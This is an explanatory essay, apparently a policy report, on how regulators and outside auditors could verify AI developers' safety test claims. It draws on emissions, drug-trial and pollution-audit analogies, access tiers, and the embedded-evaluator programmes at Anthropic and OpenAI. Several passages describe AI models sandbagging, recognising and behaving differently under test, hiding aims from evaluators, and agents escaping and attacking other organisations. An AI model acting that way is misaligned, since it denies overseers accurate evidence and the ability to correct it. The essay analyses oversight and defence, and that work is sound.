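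Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies or researchers had not submitted the unfavourable trials or journals had rejected them, so even a bias this large doesn't prove that anyone set out to mislead. For some of the older drugs, though, the bias had lasted about two decades, and no single article would have revealed it.

The FDA knew that each test had taken place, but the doctors did not. Like the doctors, an official who reads an AI developer's system card usually doesn't know which tests took place. Nobody outside the developers can currently make the same comparison between system cards and complete records, but someone could if registration of AI tests were compulsory.

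### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

One remedy for self-reporting is to require an outside tester, as Gujarat's pollution regulator did. It required many industrial plants to submit a yearly report from an independent auditor who had measured their air and water pollution. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and could hire a different one the next year.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made several changes:

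- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, so a plant could not reward or punish an auditor through payment.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned to a random selection of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, which are tiny airborne particles of soot and dust, but repeat measurements at plants in both groups found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, so they satisfied the regulator and would not have looked strange in a single report.

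Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, for different plants, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This is strong evidence that the old system, and not just the character or skill of particular auditors, caused the false reports.

Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations across all the pollutants measured, or about a fifth of the typical variation between readings. The largest polluters made most of the cuts. The regulator tended to reserve severe penalties for extreme violations, so these plants were the most likely to face them once it could see their true readings.

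The new system combined several changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Central payment might not have worked without the repeat measurements, for example. But the random assignment of plants makes this the best evidence of the four cases that changing who controls a test can change both the report and the behaviour behind it. Gujarat also shows that an outside evaluator can still depend on the company it evaluates, though how AI developers choose and pay their outside evaluators is a separate question.

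### How well does the comparison with AI hold?

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, cite the poor record of companies checking their own work in other industries as a reason for outsiders to be sceptical of AI developers. The inference is reasonable but easy to overstate. Volkswagen and Boeing are famous because they were caught, and because Volkswagen's case involved a spectacular fraud and Boeing's involved hundreds of deaths. Manufacturers that report their tests accurately don't make the news for it, so these two scandals don't show what share of manufacturers misreport, let alone what share of AI developers do.

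Widespread suspicion doesn't establish that share either. After the Volkswagen scandal, drivers in England brought roughly 1.6 million claims against other carmakers over alleged defeat devices. In July 2026 a High Court judge in London ruled on 20 sample vehicles. She rejected most of the main allegations, according to Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026). Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* reports that she found no prohibited device in the Ford, Renault or Nissan vehicles, but did find one in various Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën vehicles.

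That ruling doesn't show that the other cars were clean on the road. The drivers had argued that emissions should barely differ between the test and ordinary driving, but the judge required proof of an intentional or otherwise impermissible purpose of making the car behave differently when it recognised the test. Appeals are likely, and a court with a broader definition might have found more violations. A law against models that deceive evaluators would also have to settle whether intent matters. If it required proof of purpose, regulators could struggle to apply it to a model that performed worse in tests for reasons nobody understood.

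The antidepressant and Gujarat studies are better guides to how common misreporting can be, since they didn't start from a scandal at one company. Turner and colleagues examined every trial the FDA had on record for the drugs they studied. Of the 36 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, 33 were missing from the journals or looked positive there. Only one of the 38 positive trials was missing. In Gujarat, false reports were the norm. These studies show that distortion can become routine when the people producing a result benefit from it and readers can't check it.

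The exact percentages still don't apply to AI. Researchers had reasons to suspect both systems before they studied them. AI developers also differ from the companies in those systems in important ways. They have fewer products, more public attention and many employees who joined because they were worried about the risks. They also have far more money at stake on each release than a Gujarati textile factory has on an audit. I know of no good way to quantify these differences.

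A more basic difference is that AI testers have no comparable agreement on how to measure. Engineers agree on what a gram of nitrogen oxides is, and the law sets a limit in those units. When the West Virginia engineers measured 15 to 35 times the limit, a difference in method could not plausibly explain the result. Drug trials are less exact, but a company commits to a main outcome in advance, and the FDA applies established statistical rules to it. METR's three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol showed the lack of such agreement in AI testing. If an outsider gets a much higher score than the developer reported, the developer may have misreported its result, or the two may only have used different methods.

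AI developers have more room to choose a convenient test result than Volkswagen's engineers did, which makes honest mistakes more likely and misreporting easier to excuse. Volkswagen's engineers had to write special software because the emissions test left them so little room. An AI developer may never need to do anything as incriminating.

But a settled method is easier to recognise. Volkswagen could detect the official test because regulators published the exact sequence of speeds and used it every time. Thompson and colleagues note that European officials were already considering randomly generated laboratory tests and measurements on the road. AI regulators could likewise vary their tests and keep some of them secret. However, Volkswagen's software looked for a few known signs, such as a steering wheel that didn't move, while a language model may use much subtler signs to recognise a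 test it has never seen.

Regulators of cars and drugs could also refuse to let a product be sold, a power most AI regulators lack. Volkswagen admitted the truth when it risked losing permission to sell its next models. Under California's SB 53, a developer doesn't need the state's approval to release a frontier model. An official who found the developer's report unconvincing could ask questions or go to court, but she couldn't withhold approval until she got a satisfactory answer.

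The biggest practical difference is what outsiders can access. The table compares the access that exposed each problem with the closest equivalent for AI.

| Case | What exposed the problem | Nearest equivalent for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Rented and borrowed cars, driven on ordinary roads | Buying access to a released model and testing it in realistic work | Versions without safeguards, and any model still unreleased |
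| Boeing | Two crashes, then internal records and interviews | An investigation after a serious incident | A way to see the records before anyone is harmed |
| Antidepressants | The regulator's file on every trial | A compulsory register of test plans and results | The register |
| Gujarat | Repeat measurements at the same plants | A second tester with the same model and settings | A right of entry, and an agreed way to measure |

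The engineers from West Virginia didn't need Volkswagen's permission, and the company didn't know which cars they would rent. Someone who downloads an openly released model is in a similar position, because the developer can't change that copy or watch the test. When a model runs only on the developer's computers, customers can pay to query it, but the developer can see their questions, can change the model overnight, and normally leaves the safeguards on. Brundage and colleagues add that when developers do share non-public information with outside assessors, they can strongly influence when the work happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

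Before release, even that limited access requires the developer's permission, so a regulator cannot test a model independently the way it could test a rented car. Developers may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and some of the most serious risks, such as theft of the model or an escape from a test environment, can arise during that time.

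## What would direct access to models reveal, and what would it miss?

Direct access means that a regulator or independent tester examines the model itself, not only the developer's report on it. Different levels of access expose different problems. An official with a customer account could discover that a model's safeguards are weaker than its developer claims, but she would need the company's files to find a test run that the developer had discarded. A model that hid its abilities or aims well enough might deceive her even if she had both the account and the files.

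### From a customer account to the developer's offices

In the earlier biology example, the invented developer published its model's score of 58 but left out the 74 it scored with a search tool and ten tries at each question. Once the model is on sale, an official can open an account and ask the questions herself, but she would probably get a score close to the post-mitigation 31. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that safeguards can conceal a model's full abilities and that limits on customers' use may leave a tester with too few answers for a reliable result. A customer account does have one advantage over deeper access, which is that the developer doesn't know the customer is a regulator and the model has fewer cues that it is being tested. If the model succeeds at a task it failed in the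 developer's evaluation, the official has good reason to investigate.

A tester with black-box access before release still sees only the model's inputs and outputs, but the developer can supply a version without refusal training and turn off the filters. The official could then add the search tool, allow ten tries and get the 74. If she can also read the model's chain of thought, she has a better chance of telling a refusal or deliberate underperformance from real inability. Access to several checkpoints would also help, because an ability that appears in an early checkpoint and vanishes from a later one may still be present but hidden.

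Black-box testers can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 499 times out of 500. A tester who asks 100 times has an 82% chance of seeing only refusals, while an attacker who asks 1,000 times can expect about two answers. Grey-box access includes the probability that the model assigns to each next word. If the first word shows whether the model will refuse, the tester can read the 1-in-500 chance from one query. Grey-box access also lets testers fine-tune the model, which was the most effective method in the sandbagging contest described earlier.

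White-box access also gives testers the model's full internal workings, including its activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Testers can search these for signs of dishonesty, or alter them and see how the answer changes. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model, so the evidence for these methods came from models that anyone can download.

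Even with full access to the model, the official could not learn how many times the company's staff had run the biology test. Internal test logs could show this, and might also show when the staff chose the threshold and which tests they rehearsed but never registered. Training records could help explain a model's behaviour, for example if the training data included material that taught it to underperform. Outside testers have sometimes had to take a company's word about such records. Charnock and colleagues mention an evaluation in which OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

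On site, an inspector can also interview staff and watch how they make decisions. Volkswagen's supervisors could tell engineers to destroy a document, but the engineers still knew what had been in it. An inspector might see how a model behaves when the company uses it for its own work, where nothing in particular indicates a test.

| Form of access | Developer misreporting it could expose | Model deception it could expose | What could stay hidden |
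|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Exaggerated claims about safeguards | Different behaviour in tests and ordinary use | Abilities behind the safeguards; unreleased models |
| Version without safeguards | Weak elicitation; post-mitigation scores presented as the model's full ability | Underperformance that the model mentions in its reasoning | Rare behaviour; discarded runs |
| Grey-box and white-box access | Shallow unlearning presented as removal of an ability | Sandbagging that fine-tuning reverses; internal signs of dishonesty | Discarded runs; aims that current methods can't detect |
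| Training records and test logs | Selected runs, dropped tests and thresholds chosen afterwards | Strange patterns of failure across many tests | Anything that staff deleted or never recorded |
| Presence on site | Gaps between written policy and practice | Misbehaviour in the company's own work | Whatever the staff conceal or don't know |

### How a deceptive model can pass

Suppose a model with a hidden aim behaves perfectly whenever it might be under test. Nobody could tell it apart from a model with no hidden aim by reading their transcripts from the same tests. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, conclude that tests of behaviour can show that a model has an ability, but not that it has no hidden aim or that it isn't deceiving its testers.

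Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and knows that an honest model always passes her test. If a deceptive model always passes too, a pass leaves the chance at 10%, however often she repeats the test. If the test instead catches 60% of deceptive models, a pass lowers the chance to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.90), or about 4%. Deeper access helps only if it gives her a test that produces different results for honest and deceptive models.

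Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They also compare the access that a law's safety claims would require with the access that independent testers can routinely get, and call any shortfall an "audit gap". They judge that widely used tools can't close the gap in California's SB 53, but that better access arrangements could partly close the one in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. They reviewed 21 laws and other instruments but checked only four, including these two, against the original texts, and they acknowledge that their ratings involve judgement.

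Their argument is more persuasive about hidden aims than about hidden abilities, because fine-tuning on correct answers can restore a hidden ability. An official looking for a hidden aim has no correct answer to train on, and she may not know what the aim is.

For such cases Seth and Sankarapu want developers to supply evidence from inside the model. Suppose a developer claims that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. It would provide three things:

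- a probe that recognises from the model's activations when a prompt calls for a refusal
- an experiment showing which parts of the model cause refusals, because refusals drop when someone disables those parts
- a comparison showing that the relevant pattern appeared during safety training

An independent tester would repeat each piece of work and publish the outcome even if it failed. Someone other than the developer would set the minimum standards in advance.

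In one encouraging study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But even a probe that good would produce mostly false alarms if deception were rare. If 100 out of 100,000 answers were deceptive, it would correctly flag at least 95 and wrongly flag 999, so only about 9% of its flags would be right. A developer could also train a model to pass the probe's test without making the model any safer. Seth and Sankarapu accept this risk and hope that three different kinds of evidence would be harder to fake than one. If their method fails in trials, they think governments should demand less ambitious safety claims from developers.

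### How much auditors have to take on trust

Internal evidence about a model is of limited use if the company can choose which model to show. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, and they define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for these audits. The levels differ in length and depth of access, but most importantly in what the auditors still have to assume.

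| Level | Typical audit | What auditors still have to assume | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with black-box access to versions of one system | Most of what the company tells them is true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more with grey-box access, samples of logs and staff interviews | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | About $1 million or more |
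| AAL-3, high | Several years with white-box access to every model and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including tamper-evident records, hardware tests and surprise inspections | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

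In the invented biology case, an AAL-1 auditor might get the 74 herself, but she wouldn't learn that the company had already got it. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and could catch it choosing favourable results, if they look in the right place. If the company has logged 200 tests and the auditors examine 20 at random, they have a 10% chance of finding a single troubling result, and about a 66% chance of finding at least one if there are ten. They can't find a test that nobody logged.

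AAL-3 should expose most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes were very high. Only AAL-4, in their view, would make material deception difficult even for a company with ample resources and a strong motive. They say this would let auditors "rule out" such deception, which is slightly too strong, since they accept that AAL-4 could miss a completely new method of evasion.

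They wrote in January 2026 that AAL-1 was already achievable and that AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. One obstacle is that auditors would have to know they had seen everything that mattered, when an employee can switch off a safeguard in moments or carry a model out of the building on a USB stick. A second is that the records auditors most need are often the ones a company most needs to protect. The third is that a company can change its systems the day after an audit, so auditors would have to monitor the company continuously.

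Most of AAL-4's special tools guard against deception by people. Hardware checks and tamper-evident logs can prove which model ran and when, but a model that hides an ability from its own developer would pass them. Brundage and colleagues recognise that auditors will eventually also need methods that can rule out sophisticated deception by models, though in January they thought this need was at least a few months away.

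### Which governments can demand access?

The European Commission has the clearest binding powers, and its AI Office enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. It could begin using these powers on August 2, 2026. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can request a developer's test documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The developer must supply it and can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

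The word "incomplete" could matter because California's ban on misleading statements may not cover omissions. A company that answered a request for all its biology results with only the 58 would be giving an incomplete answer. Article 91 also offers a way to avoid the problem in Dye's model of disclosure, because the AI Office can ask for a list of every test. The office would still need a way to discover that the list was incomplete.

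The European Commission's text of *Article 92* goes further and lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself. The Office must first consult the AI Board, a body of representatives from the member states. It can then evaluate the model if the documents it has obtained are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission require access to a model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and to its source code and the computers that run it. The Commission may ask for everything that the developer's employees can use. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. These rules took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

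So far the Commission appears to have relied on questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. In October the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other organisations. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, which suggests it had not yet demanded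 access to either company's models.

It is also unclear how far these powers reach before release. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules to a model still being tested unless it got out and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On that reading, the EU would usually get its deepest access after the public could use the model. The July rules do let the Commission keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, but someone would first have to alert it to the danger.

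Britain and the United States have roughly the opposite arrangement, with access before release but no general right to it. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. OpenAI and Anthropic have also let the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine several versions of their safety filters. The companies gave the testers details of the filters' design and known weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. But because this access is voluntary, developers can set the terms. The British institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

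The White House issued an order in June 2026 seeking early access to new models. A presidential order can direct federal agencies to ask for access, but it can't force a private company to grant it unless a statute already provides that power.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and it treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

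The code doesn't define "appropriate" in any detail, so Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels. The lowest, for minor updates and low-risk models, would give testers black-box access, including to a version without safeguards, and basic information about training and testing. The middle level, for models with a significant jump in ability, would also let testers fine-tune the model and give them a detailed account of the developer's test methods. The highest would add white-box access, the developer's full internal test reports and more than 20 working days for testing.

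Charnock and colleagues believe developers could already provide the middle level of access safely. Their proposal would help most with weak elicitation, since testers with more time and better tools could look for abilities that a quick test would miss. Only the highest level would give testers the full internal reports, so a company offering a lower level could still choose which internal results to show them.

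### Is the tested model the one in use?

An official who has tested a model thoroughly still needs to know that it is the one everyone else uses. A developer could copy Volkswagen's trick and give her a weaker or more cautious version. An honest developer can create the same problem by improving the model during the evaluation. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in 20 working days that the results no longer describe the version the company releases.

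The easiest check is to compare the audited copy's behaviour with the public version's. Suppose the audited copy answers "yes" to a harmless question 60% of the time and the public version 50%. About 400 answers from each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Brundage and colleagues include statistical signatures like this in AAL-2, but say that researchers need to understand the signatures' limits better. Few researchers have studied whether such signatures can detect a change to a model's filters or to the developer's standing instructions. A developer that recognised the questions could also defeat the check by having the audited copy answer them in place of the public version.

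Cryptography could provide stronger evidence. The developer could calculate a short digital fingerprint of the file containing the model's weights and deposit it with the regulator. If anyone changed a single weight, the fingerprint would no longer match. An inspector could check the file on the company's servers this way, but a match wouldn't prove that customers' answers came from that file. A zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement without revealing the private information behind it, could link an answer to the fingerprinted model while keeping the weights secret. Anyone could check the proof without trusting an auditor. But these proofs require so much computation that, according to Brundage and colleagues, they need more research before developers can use them at scale.

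Secure hardware has come closer to practical use. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a chip that can run a program without exposing it to the computer's owner, and can produce a signed record of what it ran. This could keep both the developer's weights and the regulator's questions secret. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this on Nvidia's H100 chips, but only with small models not in commercial use. In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu thought enclaves could handle probes and some smaller experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but could not yet run the full set of internal tests on models with more than 405 billion without prohibitive costs. The method also requires everyone to trust the chip, so for AAL-4 Brundage and colleagues propose taking sample chips apart to look for tampering.

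Even perfect proof of a model's identity would not show that the company had no other models. Auditors could look for others by checking how the company used its computing power. Suppose its chips can perform 10²⁷ operations in three months, and its records account for 95% of them. The remaining 5 × 10²⁵ operations are too few to train a model from scratch above California's threshold of 10²⁶, but three successive quarters with the same gap would provide enough. Removing the safeguards from an existing model takes far less computation and could easily go unnoticed within the gap.

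### Trade secrets, stolen weights and expertise

Developers have legitimate reasons to worry about deep access. Even the word probabilities that a grey-box tester sees can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. A tester who works for several developers may unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Leaked details of a filter's weaknesses would help attackers as well as competitors.

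Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and secure reading rooms, and by giving each examiner only the information they need. They also argue that the benefits may outweigh the risks, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments. This argument is weaker, because a company that agrees to a week of black-box testing has not shown that it would gain from opening its logs. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should count a refusal of access against a company unless it has a good reason. That would give companies a reason to open their records, just as buyers' suspicion gives sellers a reason to disclose in Grossman's apple market.

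Stealing a model's weights would do more lasting damage than leaking a document, since a thief could run the model without any safeguards. But testers can do much of their work without a copy. The weights can stay on the developer's servers while testers send commands from outside, or testers can work at the company's offices. The EU's rules also require the Commission to consider an outside expert's security arrangements before appointing them. American export controls may restrict which foreign nationals can see some of the material.

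Charnock and colleagues recommend recording everything that evaluators do on a developer's systems, so that the company can detect theft or misuse. This conflicts with the independence of the test, because the developer could see from the record which questions the regulator had asked and train its next model to answer them well. That risk is presumably one reason why the Commission can order developers to switch logging off. But a developer that complied would lose one way to spot a thief who had got into an evaluator's account. A third party could keep the log sealed and open it only after a suspected breach, which would protect both sides better than either rule alone.

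Governments may also lack the staff to use the access they obtain. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' information alone. It can also appoint outside experts, including members of its scientific panel. Brundage and colleagues would rather have private auditors do much of the work, partly because they doubt governments alone would have the necessary skill and speed. Cost is a smaller obstacle for the largest developers. An audit costing $5 million a year would be 1% of the $500 million in annual revenue at which California's extra duties begin.

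Expertise matters most when an official and a developer disagree about a result. If the official gives the model ten tries and a search tool, and it scores 74 on a test where the developer reported 58, the developer can say that those conditions make the test unrealistic. The official then needs someone who knows how real attackers work to judge whether the developer is right.

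## How independent are outside testers, and what protects honest reporting?

An official who can't settle such a dispute herself will probably turn to one of a few small organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research or SecureBio. METR, among the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI started to bring in some of these organisations as embedded evaluators, outside testers who work at a developer with almost as much access as an employee. Such a tester might find a discarded run that nobody could discover by examining the model. But no law requires either company to do this, so each picks its evaluators and negotiates the terms with them.

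### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, soon promised the same. Anthropic explained why in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company wants to answer publicly for its safety decisions, but some of the information behind them could help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and publish their conclusions about the risk. Reuters reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access.

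| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Middle | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can challenge in public | None announced |
| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models' networks. Not seeing the design could matter because it affects how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly question those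 redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The company compares the arrangement to banking supervision, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. METR's position is weaker than a bank inspector's, because a bank can't choose or remove its inspectors, and they work for a regulator that can punish the bank.

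These terms might still not help with a biology score like the invented 58. SecureBio, the specialist in that field, has the fewest rights. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic let SecureBio publish a pilot review of the previous report and says it will consider giving it more access and freedom after this one.

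Money is another possible source of pressure. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend on the company they evaluate or hold equity in it. The first embedded evaluator it named was Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, and Anthropic pays for that work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. One fee probably won't sway a firm as large as Accenture, but a harsh report could damage the wider partnership.

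### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16, 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine their developer's controls, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; access limited to agreed claims, models and periods |
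| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader test of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

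Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. The non-profit Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to that. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. The public report will omit results on at least one internal-only model, but Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes to that committee. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

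The rules on talking to staff could cause more trouble. Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee could therefore hardly report a colleague's misconduct to an assessor in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, also complains that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages.

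Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee said that a colleague had thrown away a bad test result, Apollo could look for the log or ask OpenAI to confirm the account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited the conclusions, but it could not repeat the employee's account without independent evidence. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it could also keep a true account out of the report if the log had been deleted and OpenAI would not confirm what happened.

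OpenAI told the critics that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI also agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because the information is unfavourable. It may still withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, which are broad categories.

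The choice of subjects also leaves gaps. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four projects but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This first phase also doesn't focus on tests of dangerous abilities, because OpenAI chose to start with alignment and safeguards. A suspicious biology score in a system card could therefore go unexamined even if all four assessors did their work well.

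The first public dispute came within three weeks. Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo's Alex Meinke said his team could examine only one part of one model's training. An OpenAI employee replied that this part was the full training run of a frontier model, according to Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026). Both statements could be true, because one complete run may provide a great deal of evidence about that model but little about whether the company's other models behave the same way.

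Outsiders know about this disagreement because Apollo Research had negotiated the right to describe the limits on its work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency". These rights make it harder for a developer to present a narrow review as a thorough one, though they don't supply the missing evidence.

### Who controls what testers publish?

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said publicly that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI said they should have editorial independence. But Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over publication in private negotiations. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said that, as of October 5, both were still asking for strict editorial control. By October 8, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position towards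 some evaluators.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. That matches the tiers it announced a few days later. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

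The companies worried most that testers would carry trade secrets to a rival. They discussed having their own employees watch evaluators work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The worry has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. An organisation with fewer than 50 staff is an attractive target if it holds the secrets of several AI companies.

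But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose a tester discovers the hypothetical biology run that scored 74. The company could reasonably ask the tester to remove the exact prompts, which might help someone misuse the model. The tester could still report that the model had scored 74 and that the company had published only the score of 58. If the company also claimed that the run was confidential, the tester might have to write only that a redaction had affected its conclusions. An official would then know that something was wrong, but not whether it was a missing test or a minor dispute over the wording of the safety policy.

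METR has tried to reduce this uncertainty with a short statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of four companies. METR said there was no redacted information important to its conclusions beyond what the report explicitly noted. This helps readers who trust METR's judgement, but it can't cover evidence that a company never showed METR.

Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in an open letter in September, which more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also argued that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the company it assesses. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic appears to fail that condition. METR's terms at Anthropic come much closer to meeting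 the letter's conditions than any of the terms at OpenAI.

OpenAI published its own principles the same month. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), they include giving the developer time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. Security researchers commonly allow such a delay so that attackers can't exploit an unrepaired flaw. That reason is weaker for a misleading test score. A company that corrected its system card during the delay would have done the right thing, but readers should still learn that the earlier version was wrong.

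### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI invited three researchers, and METR accepted no payment. The investigation was planned as two days of work at the company but took six, over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

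If the researchers had stopped after two days, they would have based their conclusions on incomplete records. It isn't clear why the first set was incomplete, and an honest company could easily make that mistake while sorting through records of hundreds of agents. The researchers knew enough to notice the gaps, but they needed OpenAI's permission to come back.

Even six days was too short for three people to read everything, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had far worse judgement than human researchers. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Access to a vast set of records is less useful if testers don't have time to check what their tools have found.

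OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report. The researchers changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments, but said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They stood by the findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. They also said that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outside investigators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

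This candour makes the report more credible, since few investigators volunteer such information. It also shows that a company can influence a report without a veto or a fee. The researchers had a respectable reason for restraint, because a harsh report might mean that nobody investigates the next incident. But any other tester would have the same reason, and it would always soften the report. Changes of emphasis can matter as much as missing facts, as when the invented developer used only structure and emphasis to bury its 74 in an appendix.

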